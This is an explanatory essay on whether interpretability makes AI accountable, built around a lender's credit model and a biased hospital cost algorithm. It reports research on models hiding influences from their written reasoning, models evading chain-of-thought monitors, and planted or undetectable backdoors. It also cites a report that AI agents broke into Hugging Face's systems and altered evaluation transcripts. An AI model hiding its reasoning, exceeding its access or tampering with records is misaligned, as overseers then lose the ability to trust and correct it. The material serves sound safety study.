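Amodei argues for interpretability because outside tests of a model's behaviour are poor evidence of whether it deceives people. He compares relying on them to asking somebody whether they are a terrorist. He wants something like an MRI scan that would reveal a tendency to lie, a drive for power, or gaps in a model's safeguards. He points to early signs of progress, including an experiment in which teams used interpretability tools to help find a flaw planted in a model. In 2025 he expected such a scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

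He also argues that opacity keeps AI out of some markets altogether, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain. Nubank's network suggests that this barrier does not stop every lender.

Nanda used to think that only interpretability could make safeguards highly reliable. In his essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he agrees that a sufficiently capable model could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear. But he argues that people who notice this flaw in outside tests overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. The tools make errors, concepts overlap inside the model, and however much of a model researchers understand, the deception could be in the part they don't. He doubts that either approach will be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, unless there is a breakthrough.

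He proposes combining several imperfect checks instead. In a passage that Henry quotes, he calls interpretability "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", which is worth having even if it misses many things, so long as it does not miss the same things as the other layers. If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of bad actions and their failures are independent, only 4 per cent get past both. If they miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. A probe that does not depend on what a model writes has a fair chance of failing on different cases from a monitor that reads the model's text.

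The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Amodei says progress is not all or nothing, and that every advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. Nanda admits he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. They still disagree about how far the tools will get. The evidence so far favours Nanda, because Anthropic's team does not yet trust these tools as its main defence. However, the company's 2027 deadline has not passed.

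With a lender's credit model, investigators avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is the risk that a model will deliberately hide information from them. It is still difficult to prove a negative, however. A probe that finds no trace of ethnicity in one layer does not establish that ethnicity plays no part in the score. To establish that from the internals alone, a regulator would have to know that no unexamined part of the network carries the information.

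### When a model writes out its own reasons

Many language models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the lender used one to assess applications, it would have a plain-English account of every refusal. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see these passages as an opportunity for oversight, because a monitor can search them for signs of intended misconduct. They also warn that the method misses some misconduct and that the opportunity may not last.

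The reasoning a model writes out can omit what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes an experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. A model could likewise be influenced by an applicant's surname but write only about her debts.

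These figures come from older models answering questions that needed little written work. Nanda argues that on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, the model probably has to write down the intermediate steps, which would make the text more informative. That limit has since risen. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the institute's measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

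AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, but still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

There are reasons to expect the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to reason without writing to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and to some design changes. Later training, on rewards and on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of this ability and this control imperfect proxies, but concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor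 as models become more intelligent. The legal scholar Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, regards this as a threat to accountability and argues that AI must not become harder to scrutinize as it becomes more capable.

Written reasons could still serve as evidence, even if they do not match the model's computation. Nobody can verify that the written reasons courts and public offices give reflect what the official was thinking, but they are useful because they commit the institution to grounds that others can examine. A regulator could require the lender to keep the model's stated reasons for each refusal and to stand by them. The applicant could then challenge any factual error, and any mention of a forbidden ground would count against the lender. An auditor could also compare the reasons for ten thousand refusals to see whether the lender counts the same debt against women more often than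 against men.

An institution can also measure how useful a model's statements are without assuming that they faithfully describe its inner workings. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. For Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. They wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations.

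This approach is weak because acceptable reasons can hide unacceptable ones. A model that based decisions partly on surnames but cited debts as the reason would pass a check of its stated reasons, and only comparing its decisions across surnames would expose it. The approach also requires an intact record. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, outside investigators from the non-profit METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

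### If the description were complete

Suppose an expert could give a court a complete and correct description of the lender's network that a judge could understand.

Suppose the network estimated the applicant's risk at 40 per cent and the lender refuses anyone above 36. According to the description, 6 of the 40 points came from a part of the network that responds to frequent changes of address, and she had moved twice in a year. Without those points, the estimate would have been 34 per cent and she would have got the loan.

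The description would show which computation occurred, so there would be no more argument over whether LIME or SHAP explained it better. If the lender had told her that her income was the reason, the court would know this was false. The court could also see whether the network uses changes of address as a proxy for something else, and for which applicants. That might decide the case where the law forbids particular reasons. Defenders of interpretability are right to consider this a large gain.

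The court would still have to decide whether the lender may count changes of address. People who move often may miss more payments, but they may also be disproportionately young tenants and recent immigrants. The description could give the exact size of both effects, but it contains no rule for weighing one against the other. The 36 per cent cut-off is also a choice about how much risk the lender will take and how many reliable customers it will turn away.

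The court also would not know who owed the applicant a duty, even with a complete reading of the network. The provider may have trained the network on data from a period when moving house meant something different, and never warned the lender. The lender may have skipped the tests that would have revealed the problem. Or a credit bureau may have recorded one move twice. The network computes the same score from a false entry as from a true one, so a perfect description of the network would not reveal that mistake. Someone would have to check the bureau's records, and then contracts, statutes and case law would determine who should have prevented the error.

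The court would also have to decide on a remedy. It might order the lender to assess her again, compensate her for the more expensive loan she took elsewhere, or retrain the network. A fresh assessment would help her but not the other applicants who lost 6 points for the same reason and may not know it.

*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limits of transparency. Some concern disclosure as it usually happens. An organisation can bury the important facts in a mass of material, or people can see a system's parts without understanding them. The thought experiment assumes those limits away, but others remain. Ananny and Crawford argue that accountability requires looking beyond the system itself to the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software it works within. For the loan, a description of the network would leave out the manager who chose the cut-off,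 the officer who could have overruled the score, and the bureau that supplied the file.

They also point out that people can have transparency without the power to act on what they learn. If no court or regulator could order the lender to reconsider, the applicant could know exactly why it refused her and still be unable to do anything about it.

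## Does understanding a network protect it against adversarial inputs?

Even a complete and correct description of the lender's network would not make the network harder to fool. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Models that anyone can read in full can also be fooled this way.

### A transparent model that fails

Take a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and approves the application if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the lender has published them all. Somebody now raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only 0.0001, but they all push it the same way, so together they move it by

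10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 100 = 1

An application with a score of −0.8 would go from refusal to approval. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.01, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

An accurate explanation would not reveal the alterations either. Each one shifts only one input's SHAP value, by 0.0001, so a letter giving the five main reasons for the decision would account for at most 0.0005 of a total change of 1.

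Knowing the weights does let the lender calculate how fragile the model is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the distance from an input x to the nearest point where a linear classifier changes its decision:

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Here b is a constant, and ‖w‖, the length of the list of weights, is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example ‖w‖ is 1, so no change shorter than 0.8 can reverse a score of −0.8. The change above has a length of 1. The lender can therefore measure the weakness exactly, but can remove it only by changing the model.

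The number of inputs matters more than whether people can read the weights. If a points table had 20 inputs and its weights had the same overall length of 1, changing every input by 0.01 could move the score by at most 0.045. Rudin's advice to use simple models would help here only because simple models tend to have few inputs. Nubank's transformer processes raw transactions, so in principle a manipulator could make small changes in many more places.

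### How researchers found the problem

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the problem in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every network and image they tested, they found an altered version that people could hardly tell from the original but the network misclassified. Random noise did far less damage. When noise made handwritten digits hard for people to read, a classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although their distortion was about a sixteenth as large.

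Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or had learned from different images. Keeping the parameters secret therefore offers limited protection, and a lender cannot easily blame openness for its network's vulnerability.

The argument that many small changes add up comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They demonstrated it on logistic regression, a linear model with a squashing function at the end, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent on the original digits to 99 per cent after they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, though people can still read such digits easily. The model was about as transparent as a model can be, since anyone can print its weights as a picture.

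### Why small changes have large effects

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested deep networks and found them markedly non-linear even close to an input, and more so in an adversarial direction than in a random one. This contradicts Goodfellow and his co-authors, who believed that deep networks are fragile because they, too, behave almost linearly near any given input. The arithmetic above therefore fully explains the fragility of linear models, but not that of deep networks.

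Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They call a pattern φ(x) useful if it goes together with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1:

E[ y·φ(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

The pattern is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make:

E[ min over δ of y·φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

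Many patterns in data help a network make accurate predictions but become unreliable when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these fragile patterns along with the robust ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a training set so that a standard network misclassified it, then changed its label to match the mistake. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to people the new training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The small alterations must have contained real information about what cats look like, since nothing else in the pictures pointed to the right answer.

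If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, a faithful explanation has to include those patterns, even though they mean nothing to the reader. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails is easier to follow but leaves out part of what produced the answer. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot make explanations both faithful and meaningful to people without changing how they train the model.

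Adversarial images can exploit quirks of one network's parameters as well as fragile patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these quirks adversarial bugs. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether images that fooled the original also affected the copies. If an image did, its alteration had probably used a pattern in the data; otherwise, it had exploited a bug. When they flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images at random, the network returned to the right answer for 86 per cent of images chosen to exploit bugs, but for only 4.5 per cent of ordinary adversarial images. So someone who knew every predictive pattern in the lender's data still would not know all of the network's weak points.

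### Readable networks may be sturdier

Defenders of interpretability have a good reply, which is that the same thing may make networks both fragile and hard to read. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect superposition, the spreading of many concepts over fewer units. Suppose the concept "unreliable payer" overlaps slightly with m unrelated concepts, by amounts ε₁ to εₘ. An adversary who activates each of those by a small amount δᵢ adds

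Σᵢ δᵢεᵢ

to "unreliable payer". Each term is negligible but the sum may not be, just as in the linear classifier.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that represent 100 concepts with 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and training them to resist such examples reduced superposition. In a real image model, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions more accurately, which suggests those versions had less superposition. The explanation is far from settled. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, as Gorton and Lewis do, thinks researchers have misread the evidence for superposition.

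Other results link interpretability and robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training on a digit classifier, mixing adversarial examples into its training data. Its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and its weights became easier to interpret. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) cites earlier work in which a training penalty meant to improve interpretability also improved robustness. The paper proposes using LIME to find inputs that a model should not rely on, masking them, and retraining the model.

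A developer who can interpret a network may therefore be better able to repair it. In all these cases, though, the protection came from training the model differently, so an auditor who interprets the lender's network without changing it leaves it just as vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

### Explanations can also be fragile

A small change to an input can completely change the explanation without changing the decision. Suppose a network scores a loan applicant's risk as the larger of two numbers, 40.0 per cent based on her debts and 39.9 per cent based on her changes of address, and the lender refuses her. An explanation method that considers only very small changes to her application will attribute the refusal entirely to her debts. If the address figure rises by 0.2 points, her risk rises to 40.1 per cent and the lender still refuses her, but the method now attributes the refusal entirely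 to her changes of address.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for similar instability in the features that researchers identify in language models. They tested five families of small open models, the largest with about 2 billion parameters, and compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing one word in a sentence with a dictionary synonym. On average, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 stayed the same, depending on the model and the tool. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 5 to 14 stayed the same. A safety monitor that relies on such features could therefore misjudge a dangerous request.

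Some of these changes may be accurate, because the model can also react to a new wording. Ladner and Althoff report that the one-word swaps changed the model's prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases, but they do not give separate results for the cases where the prediction stayed the same. They calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the tool's numbers can differ from the model's. Retraining a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, an older language model, lowered this limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a rewording, which they attribute to the model's own instability. If they are right, better explanation tools will not produce stable explanations until the models are more robust.

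### Backdoors that an auditor cannot find

The weaknesses discussed so far were accidental, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a deliberate one in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays a dishonest provider to train its loan classifier. The provider plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly. The provider then sells these changes as a "profile-cleaning" service. Testing the classifier on past applications won't reveal the backdoor to the bank, because practically no real application activates it by chance.

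The bank might hope to find the backdoor by inspecting the network. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some networks this is hopeless. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ one with a backdoor, and let T be any test that an auditor could finish in a reasonable time. Even if the auditor has every parameter and all the training data,

| P(T flags h̃) − P(T flags h) | ≈ 0

The test flags honest and backdoored networks almost equally often, so its result barely helps tell them apart. The proof applies even if the agreed training method produces perfectly robust classifiers. The provider could deliver a classifier that looks exactly like those but has an adversarial example for every input.

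The theorem relies on the widely used but unproven assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) have no efficient solution. It also covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training of all the layers. They also prove a similar result for auditors who can only query the model. That result applies to every kind of model and requires a weaker assumption. Neither result is evidence that any real lender's network has a backdoor.

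An auditor who has all of a network's parameters but misses its backdoor has not understood the network, since a complete description would include the backdoor. But she cannot know that her description is complete, because no efficient test can distinguish a network with the backdoor from one without it.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that a common type of backdoor, in which the attacker only supplies poisoned training data, is easier to defend against. The labels in that data teach the model to respond to a secret trigger. Because the model learned the trigger rule from those labelled examples, a defender with full access and as many examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument.

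The defender still needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and she may get these only after an attack. Reconstructing a trigger is also a different task from detecting a backdoor. The proof does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which a provider plants by a different method.

### Explanations as evidence of tampering

Explanations can help in a more modest way. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (August 2026), Liu and Zou tested two 7-billion-parameter language models that sort texts, for example by topic or toxicity. They had poisoned the models so that a hidden trigger in the text forced a label of the attacker's choice. Without any defence, the trigger worked at least 98.7 per cent of the time.

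Their check asks the model for a short reason along with each label and measures how well the reason matches the text:

drift = 1 − max(share of the reason's words that occur in the text, similarity to the closest clause)

If the drift is unusually high compared with 256 harmless examples, a person reviews the case. The reason does not have to be faithful for the check to work, because a trigger often changes the label without producing a reason that fits the text. In 37 of 40 combinations of model, dataset and type of attack, fewer than 2 per cent of the triggered texts got past the check with the attacker's label. In the worst combination, half did. The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7 per cent of harmless texts.

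The check did much worse when the attacker had also shaped the model's explanations. Even when it could send 10 per cent of harmless texts for review, 69 to 92 per cent of these attacks got past the basic version and 46 to 63 per cent got past an extended one. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". Their result is compatible with the theorem about undetectable backdoors, because the check screens individual inputs as they arrive and does not try to certify the whole model. A lender could use such a check to select applications for human review, but passing it would not show that an application was genuine.

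### A guarantee that needs no explanation

Cohen and colleagues found a way to limit the effect of small changes without knowing anything about the network's internals. It is called randomised smoothing. Instead of running the network f once on an application x, the lender runs it on many copies of x, adds random noise to every input of each copy, and uses the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

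The last expression stands for bell-curve noise of typical size σ, drawn separately for each input. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier g gives the same answer for every altered version of x within the distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and −1.28 for 10 per cent. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then

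R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof uses the overlap between noisy copies of the original application and noisy copies of a version shifted by a distance d. Many copies of the shifted version could equally have come from the original, which limits how far the leading answer's share can fall. With two possible answers, that share is at least Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ turns positions back into probabilities. For d = 0.3, at least 75 per cent of the copies still get the original answer. At d = 0.64, this minimum falls to 50 per cent and the decision could change.

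Because this worst case covers every possible f, the guarantee holds for a network that nobody understands, even one designed by a dishonest provider. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore recommend smoothing to neutralise a backdoor without having to find it. They warn that smoothing works only against changes no larger than the noise was meant to cover, and that an attacker who knows this limit can use larger ones.

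The method has drawbacks. The lender can only estimate p_A. Cohen and colleagues did so with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. If no answer has a clear lead, the method gives none. More noise allows a larger R but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best classifier for a distance of 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67 per cent, and 49 per cent of its answers were both correct and certified. For their best classifier at a distance of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent. These results are from 2019, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than the current record.

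Other methods calculate a guarantee from the network's parameters, so white-box access can help. As of 2019, however, the exact methods among these had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

The guarantee also leaves many changes uncovered. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 covers changing a hundred pixels by 0.064 each, or ten thousand by 0.0064 each. The attack on the linear classifier had a length of 1, so the guarantee would not cover it. Cohen and colleagues prove that p_A and p_B alone cannot support a guarantee for any larger region. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to protect regions of other shapes with different noise.

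For a lender, false information is probably a bigger concern than tiny changes. An applicant who doubles her stated income moves far outside any useful R. Adding a little noise to a yes-or-no answer or to the number of missed payments also has no clear meaning. Above all, the guarantee covers a decision's consistency, not its correctness. If the network refuses the applicant because of a mistake in her credit file, the smoothed version may refuse her more consistently.

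### What recent tests measured

Crawford and colleagues also measured how much protection training can provide. They repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had filtered a set of images to keep mainly the patterns that a robust network relies on, and found that ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. Crawford and colleagues then compared this approach with adversarial training. The table shows their results alongside the language-model figures from the same year.

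| Test, 2026 | Change to the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with adversarial training (Crawford and colleagues) | Each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range | 61.6% of answers correct |
| Image classifier with ordinary training on filtered images (Crawford and colleagues) | The same | 2.0% of answers correct |
| Small language model (Ladner and Althoff) | One word replaced by a synonym | Predicted next word changed in 21% of cases |
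| Two poisoned language models (Liu and Zou) | Hidden trigger in the text | Attacker's label in at least 98.7% of cases without a defence |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Adversarial training clearly helps with images, but the classifier still got almost four in ten altered images wrong. Crawford and colleagues attribute the poor result for the filtered images to fragile patterns that the filtering left behind.

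Unlike a certified figure, the 61.6 per cent was measured against a particular attack, and a stronger attack might lower it. Cohen and colleagues point out that later attackers broke many defences that had seemed to work. The models in the table are also all small research models. Their results show that the problem persisted in 2026, but provide little evidence of how often the largest commercial models fail or how often anyone manipulates a credit model in practice.

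### When an outsider causes the error

If someone tampered with the refused applicant's file, or planted a trigger that caused the refusal, a faithful explanation might not reveal it, just as it might not reveal an ordinary mistake in her file. An investigator would therefore have to compare the input the network received with the original records and find out who had access to them.

Many people may have had the chance to tamper with a network. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) describe how attackers can get in through purchased data, pre-trained networks and software libraries, or through live user data if the system keeps learning from it. Attackers who adapt might get around any single published defence, so Berghoff and colleagues recommend combining protections at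 several levels, including conventional IT security and good documentation.

Whoever tampered with the system is to blame, but that does not settle what the lender and the provider owe the applicant. She usually cannot identify the attacker and had no influence over the defences. The lender chose the network and the provider. Even without understanding the network, it can keep the original applications, restrict access to them, test how easily small changes reverse a decision, and send suspicious cases to a person. Researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2013, so "nobody could explain the network" seems a weak excuse for a lender that never tested for them.

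Undetectable backdoors are a harder case, because a lender could take every reasonable precaution and still miss one. The lender could ask the provider to prove mathematically that it followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works better when the provider supplies only computing power than when it supplies the expertise, and that the proof must cover all the inputs to training. Without such a proof, they argue, anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted provider has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

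They mean this as a security warning, not a legal rule, but it supports holding the lender liable to the applicant first and letting the lender recover the cost from the provider. If the law required proof of carelessness, the applicant might get nothing, because a lender that missed an undetectable backdoor was not necessarily careless. Strict liability would compensate her anyway, but it would make the lender pay for something it could not have found.

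## Can an explanation reveal bias inherited from data?

A lender's network can treat people unfairly even if nobody tampers with it, because it learns from records of past customers. Those records can leave people out, reflect unfair treatment, or measure the wrong thing. A network that fits the records accurately will reproduce these faults, and a faithful explanation may describe them in terms that sound harmless.

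### How data carry bias into a model

Some datasets contain too few examples of certain people. Kusner and Loftus (2020), reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, mention software that detects Black people's faces poorly, probably because its developers trained it mainly on white people's. The lender's data has a similar gap, since the lender knows how people repaid only if it lent to them. If it has rarely lent to recent immigrants, its network's estimates for them will be less reliable. A SHAP explanation won't reveal this, because it divides up an estimate in the same way whether or not the estimate is reliable.

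In other datasets, the labels (the recorded outcomes a model learns to predict) are themselves unfair. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that hiring algorithms learn from employers' decisions or supervisors' ratings, which reflect racial and gender bias. Policing algorithms learn from recorded crime, which depends partly on whom the police watch. Checking such a model against more labels of the same kind will not expose the bias, because the new labels contain it too.

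A label can also be accurate but stand for the wrong thing. Developers often cannot measure what they want to predict, so they predict something they can measure instead, such as medical spending in place of illness.

Deleting a protected attribute such as ethnicity from the data leaves its proxies in place. Kusner and Loftus describe a parole algorithm that ignores ethnic origin but uses the number of previous offences, which may reflect biased policing. Removing every input that may reflect such bias could leave the developers with no data.

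Even a bank statement can contain proxies. *MortarBench* (2026) tested language models on mortgage applications by adding deposits from people with English or non-English names, then asking which deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, the models classified deposits from people with non-English names as foreign 58.3 percentage points more often than deposits from people with English names. A redesigned system reduced the gap to 33.1 points. The test did not ask the models whether to approve the loan, but a loan officer might well scrutinize an applicant with "foreign" income more closely.

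Explanations are most useful for detecting proxies, because they can list a postcode or a payer's name among the main factors, but somebody still has to recognise that factor as a proxy. A network can also combine hundreds of weak proxies, each with a SHAP value too small to appear in the applicant's letter.

### A true explanation of an unfair decision

Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing care to its sickest patients. It cannot measure future illness directly, so it uses a model to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year and offers the extra care to anyone whose predicted costs are $7,000 or more. Each chronic condition costs $1,000 a year to treat in group A but $700 in group B, whose members find it harder to get treatment. Costs stay the same from year to year, so past spending predicts them perfectly.

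| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $7,000 (admitted) | $4,900 (refused) |
| 8 | $8,000 (admitted) | $5,600 (refused) |
| 9 | $9,000 (admitted) | $6,300 (refused) |
| 10 | $10,000 (admitted) | $7,000 (admitted) |

The hospital accepts group A patients with seven conditions, but group B patients need ten. If a group B patient with eight conditions asks why the hospital refused her, it can truthfully say that her past spending was too low and that it would have accepted her if that spending had been $1,400 higher. The model is very easy to interpret because it has only one input and one rule, and it does not use group membership.

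The patient would need to know that her group receives less treatment for the same illness. Nobody could find this by reading the model, because it is a fact about the health system. Adding group membership to the inputs would not help, because the model already predicts costs without error. The hospital would have to predict something other than costs, such as the number of conditions each patient has.

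### The algorithm that predicted costs

Obermeyer and colleagues found this problem in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. At one large academic hospital, the researchers compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 with their later medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

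The algorithm did not use race. It predicted total medical costs from insurance claims about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients therefore had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

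The researchers estimated the effect on admissions by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target:

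| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, though any of these targets might seem reasonable. To find this out, the researchers needed the algorithm's scores, its target, and independent records of patients' race and health, but they did not have to interpret its parameters.

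The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined health with costs, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

In public, the manufacturer, Optum, was more defensive. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes it calling the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were also supposed to rely on other information, above all the doctor's expertise. However, doctors had corrected little of the bias in the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been selected at random and 26.9 per cent if those with the worst predicted health at each score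 level had been selected.

Omar adds in *Unabashed Bias* that the manufacturer defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure underserved patients got effective care. The manufacturer was right about the accuracy, but its defence shifts responsibility from the provider to the deployers, who had bought a tool for finding patients in need.

New York's financial and health regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Two US senators wrote to the heads of major insurers. In 2020 members of Congress also wrote to a federal health research agency, and the work that followed produced *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*. Yet in his 2024 Senate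 testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use.

### Why no single case shows the bias

Obermeyer told Healthcare Innovation, for *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, that nobody had caught the problem: neither the manufacturer nor the hospitals, doctors or patients. This is not surprising. A doctor who saw a low score for a sick Black patient could put it down to ordinary error, since every model misjudges some people. The bias becomes visible only when somebody compares average illness among Black and White patients with the same score R:

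E[ conditions | R, Black ] − E[ conditions | R, White ]

At the 97th percentile this difference was one condition. To calculate it, the researchers needed patients' race, which the hospital had recorded from patients' own reports, and a measure of illness that did not depend on spending. A lender that deletes ethnicity from all its files to be fair cannot make this kind of comparison. It could instead withhold ethnicity from the network and use it only for testing, with enough cases to tell a real gap from chance.

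The test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest, changing only the race, would not have worked here because the algorithm had no input for race, so every score would have stayed the same. Researchers can also change a name or another clue to ethnicity. Kusner and Loftus warn that these experiments can underestimate discrimination, because ethnicity is complex and few aspects of it are as easy to change as a name.

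A defender of transparency could fairly reply that an attentive buyer would have spotted the problem if told "this score predicts costs". In his testimony, Obermeyer asks for this disclosure and complains that many developers still sell cost predictions as predictions of health needs. He also wants independent tests of accuracy for each protected group. Neither measure requires opening the black box. He has some interest in the proposal because he co-founded a company that runs such tests, though it offers them as a free public service.

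### Equal in what respect?

Measuring a gap does not show whether it is unfair. Suppose the lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 80 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay. These shares, 80% and 50%, are the groups' base rates. Let D = 1 mean that the lender approves the loan and Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay.

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require the same approval rate in both groups:

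P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

Equal error rates, or equalised odds, require the lender to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. Good borrowers must have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, and so must people who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* also lists a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which requires only the first of these two equations.

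The table compares three ways of deciding on the 200 applications:

| | Approved, A / B | Good borrowers refused, A / B | Defaulters approved, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
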